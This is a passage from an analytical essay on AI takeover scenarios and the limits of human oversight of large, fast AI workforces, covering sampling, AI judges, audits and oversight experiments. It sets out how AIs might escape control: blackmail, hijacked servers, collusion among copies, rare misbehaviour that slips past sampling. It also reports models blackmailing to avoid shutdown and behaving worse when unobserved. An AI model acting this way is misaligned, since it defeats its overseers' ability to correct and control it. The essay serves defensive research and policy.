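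These inputs are rough. The computing power assumed for running each copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and her figure would give only 30 million copies from the same training run. Karnofsky chose numbers that fit a system arriving around 2036, and says all of her central assumptions together would give a larger population at a later date. The copies could also earn money and rent more hardware, and he thinks this could quickly bring the population into the billions.

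A developer could use the same computing power to run fewer, faster copies. Three million copies working at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 300 million at normal speed. Karnofsky's estimate is therefore close to Amodei's millions of fast instances, although it rests on different assumptions.

Karnofsky compares such a population to a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. If that would worry us, he argues, so should the AIs. He accepts that if everyone could see what the AIs were attempting, people could shut down the relatively few places where most of them run. So the AIs would first need somewhere safe to operate. They could recruit human allies through promises or blackmail and have them rent servers. They could also exploit security holes to take over a company's machines while appearing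 to work hard for the company.

Human criminals and spies already do all of these things. These methods work only as long as the overseers don't notice, so Karnofsky's argument depends on supervision failing before the takeover begins. A large workforce makes that failure more likely, because nobody can read everything that 300 million workers write. But a large conspiracy also has many members who might expose it. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plan in a given year, people could expect about 300 leaks that year, so the AIs would do better to tell only a few copies. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from peace to open fighting once they see a chance of winning.

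Amodei's thought experiment combines speed with numbers. He takes the part of a national security adviser assessing a new country of about 50 million geniuses. He supposes that the country divides its efforts among software, cyber operations, physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft. He thinks that if it chose to take over the world, it might well succeed, either by force or through influence and control.

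The no-leap assumption weakens his case because it replaces his geniuses with ordinary experts. At ten times human speed, they would do roughly as much thinking as 500 million skilled people, but existing states have large populations too, and none has taken over the world. His case then depends on the AI country having an advantage that a human country lacks. The most likely one is that its citizens might act together much more closely.

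### Whether the copies would act together

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman explains why copies might cooperate better than people do. He was writing about emulations, software models of human brains accurate enough to behave as the original people would. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

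Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. Experience might change these over time, so Shulman imagines copies that agree to work for a while and then be deleted and replaced by fresh copies from the same saved state. He calls a group of such copies a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims. They could cooperate in a strike or a revolt, where each human worker would be tempted to leave the risk to someone else. Threats would also have less effect on them. A country that lost 90 percent of its people in a war would face disaster, but a superorganism could replace such losses as soon as it had the hardware.

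Companies already run AI instances in a similar way and usually end each one when its task is done. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of one to three models, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

This arrangement could also help the overseers. Shulman points out that people could test a saved emulation exhaustively, put it in staged situations, and inspect its software directly. If they trusted the result, they could run any number of copies and replace them before their values drifted. But this works only if the tests reveal the emulation's real motives. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

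The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that shared values would help as much as Shulman expects. He argues that even agents with identical values can coordinate quite poorly, because many other things affect coordination. Two people may both want to meet in a strange city and still fail to find each other if they haven't agreed on a place. He also observes that people in a family or firm share values more closely than people in a nation do, and that keeping a large group loyal can take a lot of resources. Copies that do different jobs will adapt to those jobs, and replacing them all with a fresh copy throws away what they have learned. He concedes that copies of one trained worker could coordinate somewhat more easily.

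Copies can also share a character without sharing a goal. A commenter under Hanson's post remarks that copies who each care most about the individual will not make much of a superorganism. Each copy of a selfish person would want its own survival, so a million copies would have a million different goals.

Hanson's objections make a worldwide alliance of AIs less likely, but escaping supervision may take far less. If only 1 percent of Amodei's 50 million geniuses worked together, that would be half a million. Amodei worries that even a small fraction of instances, if misaligned, could do great damage with technologies that favour attack over defence.

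None of these arguments shows that the AIs would want to escape. Vinge and Yudkowsky imagine human captives, so readers take the motive for granted. Karnofsky openly assumes it and leaves the reasons for later. Amodei calls "if it chose to" the key question. He rejects both the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power and the view that AI will do only what people ask. He worries that training produces strange behaviour that nobody predicted, some of which could be both persistent and destructive.

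Experiments have provided some evidence that a motive to resist people can arise in AI. In one, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other companies often did the same. These were artificial scenarios in which a single AI acted to preserve itself, so they don't show that a whole population would share the motive.

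### Turning thought into power

Even a united population of AIs would have to turn its thinking into control over the world, and how much its speed helps depends on how much of that job is thinking. Suppose a project takes people a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits. At 100 times human speed, the thinking takes less than two days, but the waiting still takes six months, so the project goes only about twice as fast. Breaking into a computer involves much less waiting, so it is one of the most likely ways for fast AIs to gain power. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

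People also control the buildings, the electricity and the robots. Amodei answers that AIs could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build their own. He adds that AIs may not need bodies, since people already do a lot for others they have never met. This is plausible for a single errand, like delivering a parcel, but harder to believe of a factory or an army, where many people would have to follow instructions for months without asking who was giving them.

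The most developed reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but argue that the danger comes from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People could lose control if AI systems turned their capabilities into power and then used that power against human interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly try to prevent AI from misusing power by giving it the right goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining that power.

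Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people don't have to match an AI's speed or intelligence to keep control of it. In their view, high speed is irrelevant to most work, and where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole. They also don't want people to approve every action, because they expect that reviewers would end up rubber-stamping whatever the AI did, or that competitors who skipped the reviews would win.

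They recommend measures that engineers already use with other complex systems. An agent should have access only to what it needs for its task, so one that updates a shop's website would not have the password to its bank account. Automatic circuit breakers should stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. For example, a bank's software could freeze an account after a certain number of transfers in a minute, which would work as well against a genius as against a faulty program. Designers should also make actions reversible where they can, so that a slow overseer has time to change her mind.

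Such controls work well against speed, because a circuit breaker also runs at machine speed, but they protect less completely against large numbers of instances. A million instances can search a company's software for the one hole its engineers missed, and Karnofsky thinks such holes are widespread. Instances with legitimate access could also spread their transfers over many accounts so that no account reached the limit.

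Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This matters for the thought experiments because Vinge's prisoner and Yudkowsky's captives both get free by persuading somebody. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise experiments in which people who are persuaded give up little or nothing, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, whereas a guard who let an AI out would risk much more.

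Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Vinge about whether companies would keep the controls in place. Vinge argued in 1993 that any rules strict enough to make an AI safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But regulators can see a car crash and trace it to one company, whereas customers may never learn that a firm has stopped checking its agents. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, which would make it harder to understand and control. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover much of what Amodei's adviser would worry about.

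The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overturn any calculation about what AI cannot do. This objection relies on a leap in ability. If there is no such leap, the calculations still apply, and the controls only have to withstand opponents who think like human experts, though there may be millions of them and they may be very fast.

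If the AIs are faster and more numerous than human geniuses but no smarter, some human expert could recognise any plan they made. An investigator who found a rented server, a forged log or a suspicious order to a laboratory could work out what it was for. But she might find it too late, because the AIs had finished within a day, or never find it among the work of millions of instances.

Speed and numbers can also do harm when no AI is trying to escape. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, which largely sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor, warns that the ability to act at great volume and speed is a risk in itself. When employers discriminated against women or minorities in the past, a person had to make each rejection. An AI that screens applicants for thousands of employers could reject a million people in an afternoon for the same bad reason. Any personnel manager could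 understand each rejection, but somebody would have to review enough of them to notice the pattern.

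## How much people can read, and what sampling, AI reviewers and delays add

To notice that an AI system is rejecting job applicants for a bad reason, somebody has to look at some of the rejections. *Coverage* is the share of a system's output that people examine. It depends on how much people can read in a given time and how much the system writes in that time:

coverage = (readers × reading speed) ÷ (instances × output speed)

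Under the no-leap assumption, some expert could understand any page the system writes. Coverage measures how many of those pages an expert ever sees.

### How many readers it would take

In September 2026 Anthropic gave a figure of 30,000 agents running at the same time. If each agent writes 50 tokens (the units in which a language model handles text) a second, and a token averages about three quarters of an English word, each writes 2,250 words a minute. Adults typically read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so keeping up with one agent would take nine or ten readers, and keeping up with all 30,000 would take about 284,000 people reading day and night. If the readers worked 40-hour weeks, the company would need 1.2 million of them. A staff of 1,000 full-time reviewers would see roughly one word in 1,200.

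Amodei's thought experiment has 50 million geniuses. If they wrote at the same speed, reading everything would take nearly 2 billion full-time readers, about 40 percent of the world's working-age population.

These figures overstate the problem in some ways. Agents stop writing while they wait for programs to run, web pages to load or other agents to finish. Much of what they write is also of no interest to an overseer, such as abandoned drafts and long file listings. If agents wrote for a fifth of the time and people needed to read only 1 percent of the text, about 2,400 full-time reviewers could cover Anthropic's 30,000 agents. A large company could hire that many. But most of this reduction comes from skipping 99 percent of the text, and people can't read it all to decide what to skip. They would have to rely on a fixed rule or another AI.

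The estimate is also too low in one respect, because it assumes a reading speed of 238 words a minute, and checking is slower than reading. A reviewer has to work out what the code does and what else depends on it. If that takes ten times as long as reading, the work would need 24,000 reviewers instead of 2,400.

Better readers would help only a little. If everyone could read ten times as fast without missing anything, the company would need about 120,000 readers instead of 1.2 million, but it would need 1.2 million again once it ran 300,000 agents. It can start another agent almost immediately if it has the chips, while training another expert takes years. Better training mainly helps reviewers notice more in the pages they read and does not reduce the number of pages left unread.

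However, low coverage doesn't prove that oversight has failed. A hospital director reads very few patients' notes but may still know which wards are badly run. She can learn a lot from a small part of the record if she chooses that part well.

### What a sample can and cannot find

Suppose that a fraction p of a system's work is faulty and a reviewer checks n pieces at random. Each piece has a probability of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

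1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this formula to calculate how many audits an AI company would need. The top three rows below are theirs, and the other two were calculated with the same formula.

| Share of work that is faulty | Checks for a 50% chance of finding a failure | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
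|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the workforce. If a quarter of the work is faulty, 17 checks are enough whether the agents produced a thousand pieces of work or a billion. This makes a large population of AIs much easier to oversee, particularly when they are all copies of one model and tend to repeat the same mistakes. Reviewers who understand what they read can detect a common fault without reading everything the AIs produce.

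The formula assumes that reviewers choose at random, that failures occur independently and that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, then at a failure rate of 25 percent they spot a failure in 12.5 percent of checks, and they need 35 checks instead of 17.

Sampling can reveal an AI's habits, but it offers little protection against something the AI does only once. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 software changes in three months and people check 90 of them at random. If 500 of the changes contain a fault, the reviewers will almost certainly find at least one. But if a single change would destroy the company's backups, they have only a 0.9 percent chance of picking it, the same as the share of changes they check.

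An AI that wanted to cause harm could exploit this by behaving well in all but a few cases. Random selection would at least prevent it from knowing which cases people would check. Reviewers can also concentrate on the dangerous work. If only 200 of the 10,000 changes could affect the backups, people could read all 200 and sample the rest. Somebody would have to identify the dangerous changes in advance, which is easier when most agents have no access to the backups.

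### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which would test people instead of output. Independent auditors would pick a piece of an AI company's research, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the employees responsible to explain it. A piece could include many pull requests or the work of hundreds of agents, but whoever directed the agents and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it.

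The auditors would study the work before telling the team about the audit, then hold the meeting before anyone had time to catch up on the work. Bodkin and colleagues compare the meeting to a thesis defense and suggest a limit of about ninety minutes. Employees could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. No single person would have to understand everything, as long as someone in the room could explain each important part.

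The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it, and to know the results well. Auditors would not expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do so. If the team failed, the company would have to stop that work and pause any release that depended on it until the team could show that it understood. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. Individual employees would not face discipline, because fear of punishment would encourage them to cheat.

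This approach avoids much of the reading problem, because a team can explain in ninety minutes why it made a million-word change, just as an architect can explain a building without listing its bricks. It would also tie the pace of research to what people can understand, because a team that let its agents work much faster than it could follow would risk failing an audit.

But a team could understand its work well and still miss one harmful line. The auditors would check whether the employees knew what the code was meant to do, and might never look at that line. Nobody has yet tried the method in an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues say their grading standards are immature and that few independent organisations have the expertise to apply them. They want a pilot in which a failed audit would not stop any work.

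Bodkin and colleagues propose the audits because they think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI can produce anything beyond an expert's comprehension. Researchers on scalable oversight have mostly prepared for output that people cannot understand. Bodkin and colleagues' evidence includes statements by AI company employees and a study of open-source projects in which reviewers made fewer comments per line of code. This evidence shows that reviewers paid less attention to each line, but not how many errors got through as a result. It also doesn't show when AI will produce work too difficult for experts, so the claim that volume will become a problem first is still partly a forecast.

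### AI reviewers and their shared mistakes

One of the employees they quote, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon, says he and his colleagues have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has written. He recalls that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

A company can have all of its AI agents' work read by running one reviewing agent for each working agent, though this takes more computing. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers notice the working agents' errors. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10 percent of errors. If they miss errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same errors, one in ten does, the same as with a single reviewer.

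Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes. They could not simply count how often the models agreed, because accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90 percent of questions will both be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

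CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer. For example, on questions with five options, two unrelated models that give the right answer an average probability of 80 percent would agree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 for the right answer, plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 for the wrong ones, or 0.65 in total. If the observed agreement is 0.79, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and higher scores mean that their mistakes overlap more.

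Goel and colleagues then had nine models act as judges, marking other models' written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this was deserved, since more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. Allowing for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

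They also compared 130 models by ability and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when different companies had built them. Harder questions explained little of this similarity. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, and did not establish why the mistakes become more alike.

Later studies have found the same problem in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. To find out how much the nine votes were worth, he used a formula from survey statistics in which k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

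effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind would never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. People also disagree on many of these questions, so the models' accuracy looks worse here than it would on clearer tasks. By the same formula, the human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, which suggests that people share mistakes too, but fewer.

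Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of one set of pairs. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Using leading models from different companies barely helped, because their errors were about as strongly correlated as those of three Google models.

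When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, because the small models made different mistakes. But the mixed panel was still slightly less accurate on that set of pairs than the three leading models alone.

An AI reviewer may repeat another's mistakes even if it is a different type of AI. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, called a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. It tested only two decision models, too few to draw conclusions about the whole class.

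In a country of geniuses that all run on one trained network, the obvious reviewer would be another copy of the model that did the work. None of these studies tested a model on its own copies, but Hossain and colleagues came fairly close by training two versions of a small model that differed only in a random starting value. The two versions' errors were more strongly correlated (0.36 to 0.39) than those of different models in the same experiment (0.24 on average). Copies with identical weights would presumably share even more errors.

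These correlations concern honest mistakes, but an AI might also deliberately approve another copy's bad work. Researchers in *AI control* design combinations of AI monitors, human checks and access limits that are meant to work even if this happens.

AI reviewers are still worth having, because models that read everything and judge correctly nine times out of ten will catch far more ordinary errors than 1,000 people who see one word in 1,200. But it is dangerous to treat the models' agreement as proof. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel of judges cannot by itself detect an error that every judge endorses.

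People can check the AI reviewers by reading a random sample of the work they approved. If people read 90 approved pieces and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of all approved pieces are faulty, because a higher rate would have put at least one faulty piece in the sample 99 times out of 100. This takes much less reading than overseeing the whole workforce, but it would probably miss a single disastrous act that every AI reviewer had approved.

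### What markets learned about stopping fast machines

Overseers can also make AI agents wait. If a person takes a day to answer a question, an agent working at 10 to 100 times human speed could do 10 to 100 days of human work in the meantime. A company can prevent this by pausing the agent. If the company only delays a single action, the agent can keep building on the unapproved change or spend the equivalent of months preparing arguments for it.

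Financial markets have faced a simpler version of this problem for years, because trading programs act much faster than the people responsible for them. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes. The official findings are in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

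According to findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010), a program was trying to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of large US companies. It sold about 35,000, worth some $1.9 billion, as the price fell rapidly. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, explained that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. In slides presented later that month, the SEC (2010) also traced the start of the rebound to this safeguard.

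The five-second pause interrupted a chain of automatic reactions in which each sale lowered the price and set off more sales, though it was hardly long enough for a person to work out what had gone wrong. It covered only one market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that the selling program carried on until 2:51 and that a second shortage of willing traders began at about the time of the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee later concluded that the safeguard had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

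Regulators soon introduced longer pauses that applied everywhere at once. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. A system of price limits has since replaced that rule. Trading can also halt across the whole market. On four days in March 2020, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index stopped all US share trading for fifteen minutes, long enough for people to read the news, call each other and reconsider.

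The trading firm Knight Capital had no such safeguard inside its own systems. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, a technician forgot to copy new software to one of eight servers in July 2012. The old software on that server had once counted completed purchases and sales to determine when to stop, but Knight had moved the counting elsewhere years before. When the market opened on 1 August, the server began sending orders for 212 customer requests and didn't stop. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

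Knight's staff had several chances to notice the fault. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned it, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw large holdings building up in one account as soon as trading began. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the holdings exceeded it. The firm's main tool for watching risk depended entirely on people, sent no automatic alerts, and did not show the limits staff were supposed to enforce. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

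Knight's program was simple, and any trader at the firm could have understood any of its orders. The SEC found that the firm had no way to compare the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it, and no procedure for shutting the system down when it malfunctioned. An automatic stop linked to the $2 million limit could have halted trading long before anyone understood the cause.

### What it would cost to slow agents down

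Companies could solve the reading problem completely by limiting their agents' output to what people can read, but that limit would be very low. A staff of 1,000 full-time reviewers could read everything that about 25 agents write at full speed. A company with 30,000 agents would have to switch off all but those 25 or slow every agent to about two words a minute, and either would cut its agents' output by more than 99.9 percent. A speed limit on each agent would not be enough, because the company could run more agents.

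Making agents wait only before certain actions reduces their output much less. The loss then depends mostly on whether the actions have to happen in order. If a job has five steps and each has to wait until the next day for approval, the job takes five days however fast the agent is. But the company can run thousands of such jobs at once, so it may lose little of its total output as long as it has enough people to give the approvals. The company would still be slower than a competitor that didn't wait, and in some work the delay could do damage. For example, an agent defending a hospital's computers against a fast attack can't wait until morning for permission to block the attacker.

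Waiting for approval also helps only if someone uses the time to check the request, and reviewers who approve hundreds of requests tend to get tired and trust the machine.

A trading halt, unlike an approval, allows everything until something looks wrong and then stops everything. This suits harm that is gradual and reversible. Share prices can recover, and exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades, so a halt after the first few minutes prevents most of the lasting damage. A halt is of little use if the first act does all the harm. Stopping an agent after it has published a hospital's patient records does not make the records private again. Such acts need approval beforehand, even though it takes more time.

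### Who answers for agents that nobody can follow

The law usually holds a person responsible for what an agent does, and lawyers have begun to ask what this means when that person cannot follow the agent's work. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limits. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act fits agents poorly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that human users stand between the system and its effects. They also think occasional checks do not enable regulators to oversee agents or intervene in time. Many agents do not count as high-risk under the Act, and its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

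*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person responsible for an AI agent should make most decisions in advance. An official registry would link each agent to a person or company that answers for it. Machine-readable contracts would set out what the agent may do, and software would check every act against them before it happened. The software would refer an act to the responsible person only if the contracts did not settle whether it was allowed.

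The referrals could overwhelm people. If 30,000 agents each raised one question a day and each answer took five minutes, the company would need more than 300 people to answer them. Agents can also create more agents, each of which can raise questions. Blycha and colleagues say nobody could review the number of agents this can produce, so they would limit how often a whole group of agents could raise questions. If the group exceeded the limit, the software would restrict what the agents could do, or stop them from creating more, until the responsible person had caught up. No agent could approve a request from an agent it had created. The responsible person could stop the whole group just by withdrawing the authority of the agent at the top.

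This would make the agents' freedom to act depend on how fast people can respond, without requiring anyone to read most of the work. But the contracts would have to cover most of the situations that matter, and any situation a lawyer overlooked would be missing for every agent. Blycha and colleagues have not yet measured how much the scheme would reduce harm, and plan to test it in simulations. They also acknowledge that it could not stop someone from copying an openly available model onto an unregistered computer.

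## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system they oversee

Sampling and approvals work only if the reviewer can tell whether the work is sound, which becomes less likely the more capable an AI is than its reviewer. Outside a few fields such as chess, there is no agreed example of an AI whose ideas are beyond every human expert, so researchers mostly study smaller gaps. They have weaker AI models oversee stronger ones, or ask people to judge questions that an AI knows more about.

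### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent, which they call the Houdini. The opponent tries to get past the guard and is usually the abler of the two. Language models played both parts, and the results gave each model one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent. An Elo rating is a score, taken from chess, in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins:

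guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) ÷ 400))

The guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, about 9 percent of the time if the opponent is 400 points ahead, and about 1 percent of the time if the opponent is 800 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots based on which answers people prefer. They suggest that as general ability rises, skill at any one game is flat at first, then rises, then levels off. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly brighter one. Once two players can play noughts and crosses perfectly, more intelligence doesn't help either of them, because they always draw.

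They checked this with a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because her opponent can then reach only 17 to 20, and she can get to 21 from any of those. By the same reasoning, she should aim for 1, 6 and 11 earlier in the game. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the models' ratings roughly followed the predicted curve, levelling off once they had discovered this strategy. An overseer would want the AI's work to be like this, because once she has mastered it, a cleverer AI has no advantage over her.

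### Four games and four different results

Engels and colleagues then tried four games closer to real oversight. In one, the party game Mafia, the guards are five villagers who try to work out which player is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia removes one villager each night. Both sides played better as their general ability rose, but the villagers improved faster, so general ability helped more with detecting deception than with deceiving.

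In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a third model, the guard, picked a winner. More capable guards were right more often. More capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues had expected this, because greater skill helps the debater with the true answer as much as the one with the false answer. On one of the four sets of questions, however, more capable guards were hardly more accurate.

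In the code game, the opponent hid a flaw in a short program and the guard had to say whether the program contained one. General ability helped the opponents more than the guards, but mainly by making them better at producing a flaw that worked. Guards were no more likely to miss a working flaw when a stronger model had written it.

The last game was a simulated crisis at a fictional AI company. The opponent played an AI trying to escape, the guard played the system monitoring it, and a third model narrated five months of events and decided whether the AI got out. More capable guards did better, but more capable opponents did about as well as weak ones. The outcomes may partly reflect what the narrator treated as a plausible story. The same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12 percent of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

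### Letting each model oversee the next

If a system is too capable for one weak overseer to manage, a series of increasingly capable overseers might work. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one. If this succeeds, people treat the second model as trusted and use it to oversee a third, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

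Whether extra steps help depends on the game. Suppose a game favours guards by 800 points when both players are equally able, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill. A guard then wins half the time against an opponent who is 800 points abler. If a model halfway between them in ability oversees the opponent and is itself overseen by the original guard, the guard at each step has a 400-point advantage and wins 91 percent of the time, so both steps succeed 83 percent of the time. Four steps raise this to 88 percent. In a game that favours neither side, a guard facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9 percent of the time in one step but 6 percent in two, because needing two wins lowers the chance of success more than the smaller gaps raise it.

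Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in their own games, using the best number of steps for each.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success when the opponent is 400 points abler |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improved, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | Both sides improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
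| Simulated escape | Guards improved, opponents hardly changed | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's higher rate does not show that it is much safer. In the simulated escape, only the guards gained from greater ability, but they started so far behind that the improvement was not enough. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight in which the guard starts with an advantage and also gains more from greater ability than its opponent does.

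All these rates are far below what people accept from other dangerous technology. The paper cites a US standard for nuclear reactors that allows core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Companies would also have to succeed repeatedly. If each round of oversight has a 10 percent chance of failing, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of remaining in control falls below half after seven rounds. That takes seven years with one round a year, but only seven months if AI speeds up research so much that companies need a round every month.

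The percentages are rough, though. The strongest model in the study had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,377 and the weakest 1,103, so no two models were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues got the figures by extending their fitted lines, assuming that skill would not level off. They tested single steps and calculated the result for a chain, which leaves out any effect of one step's errors on the next. Models share many of their mistakes, so a chain of them might well miss the same thing at every step.

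The ratings are also an imperfect measure of intelligence, because people may prefer a chatbot's answers for their style. The opponents misbehaved only because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models much weaker than those of late 2026.

### Debates with people as judges

In other experiments the weaker overseer is a person. Early studies of debate, reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), often created the gap between judge and debaters by letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that such debates helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit. *On Scalable Oversight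 with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for a gap in ability, since she could understand the text if she were allowed to read it. Later trials have tested people on questions where they lack knowledge or hold strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer lowered it by 1.3 points. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges.

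Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of trials with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group instead questioned a single copy, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges.

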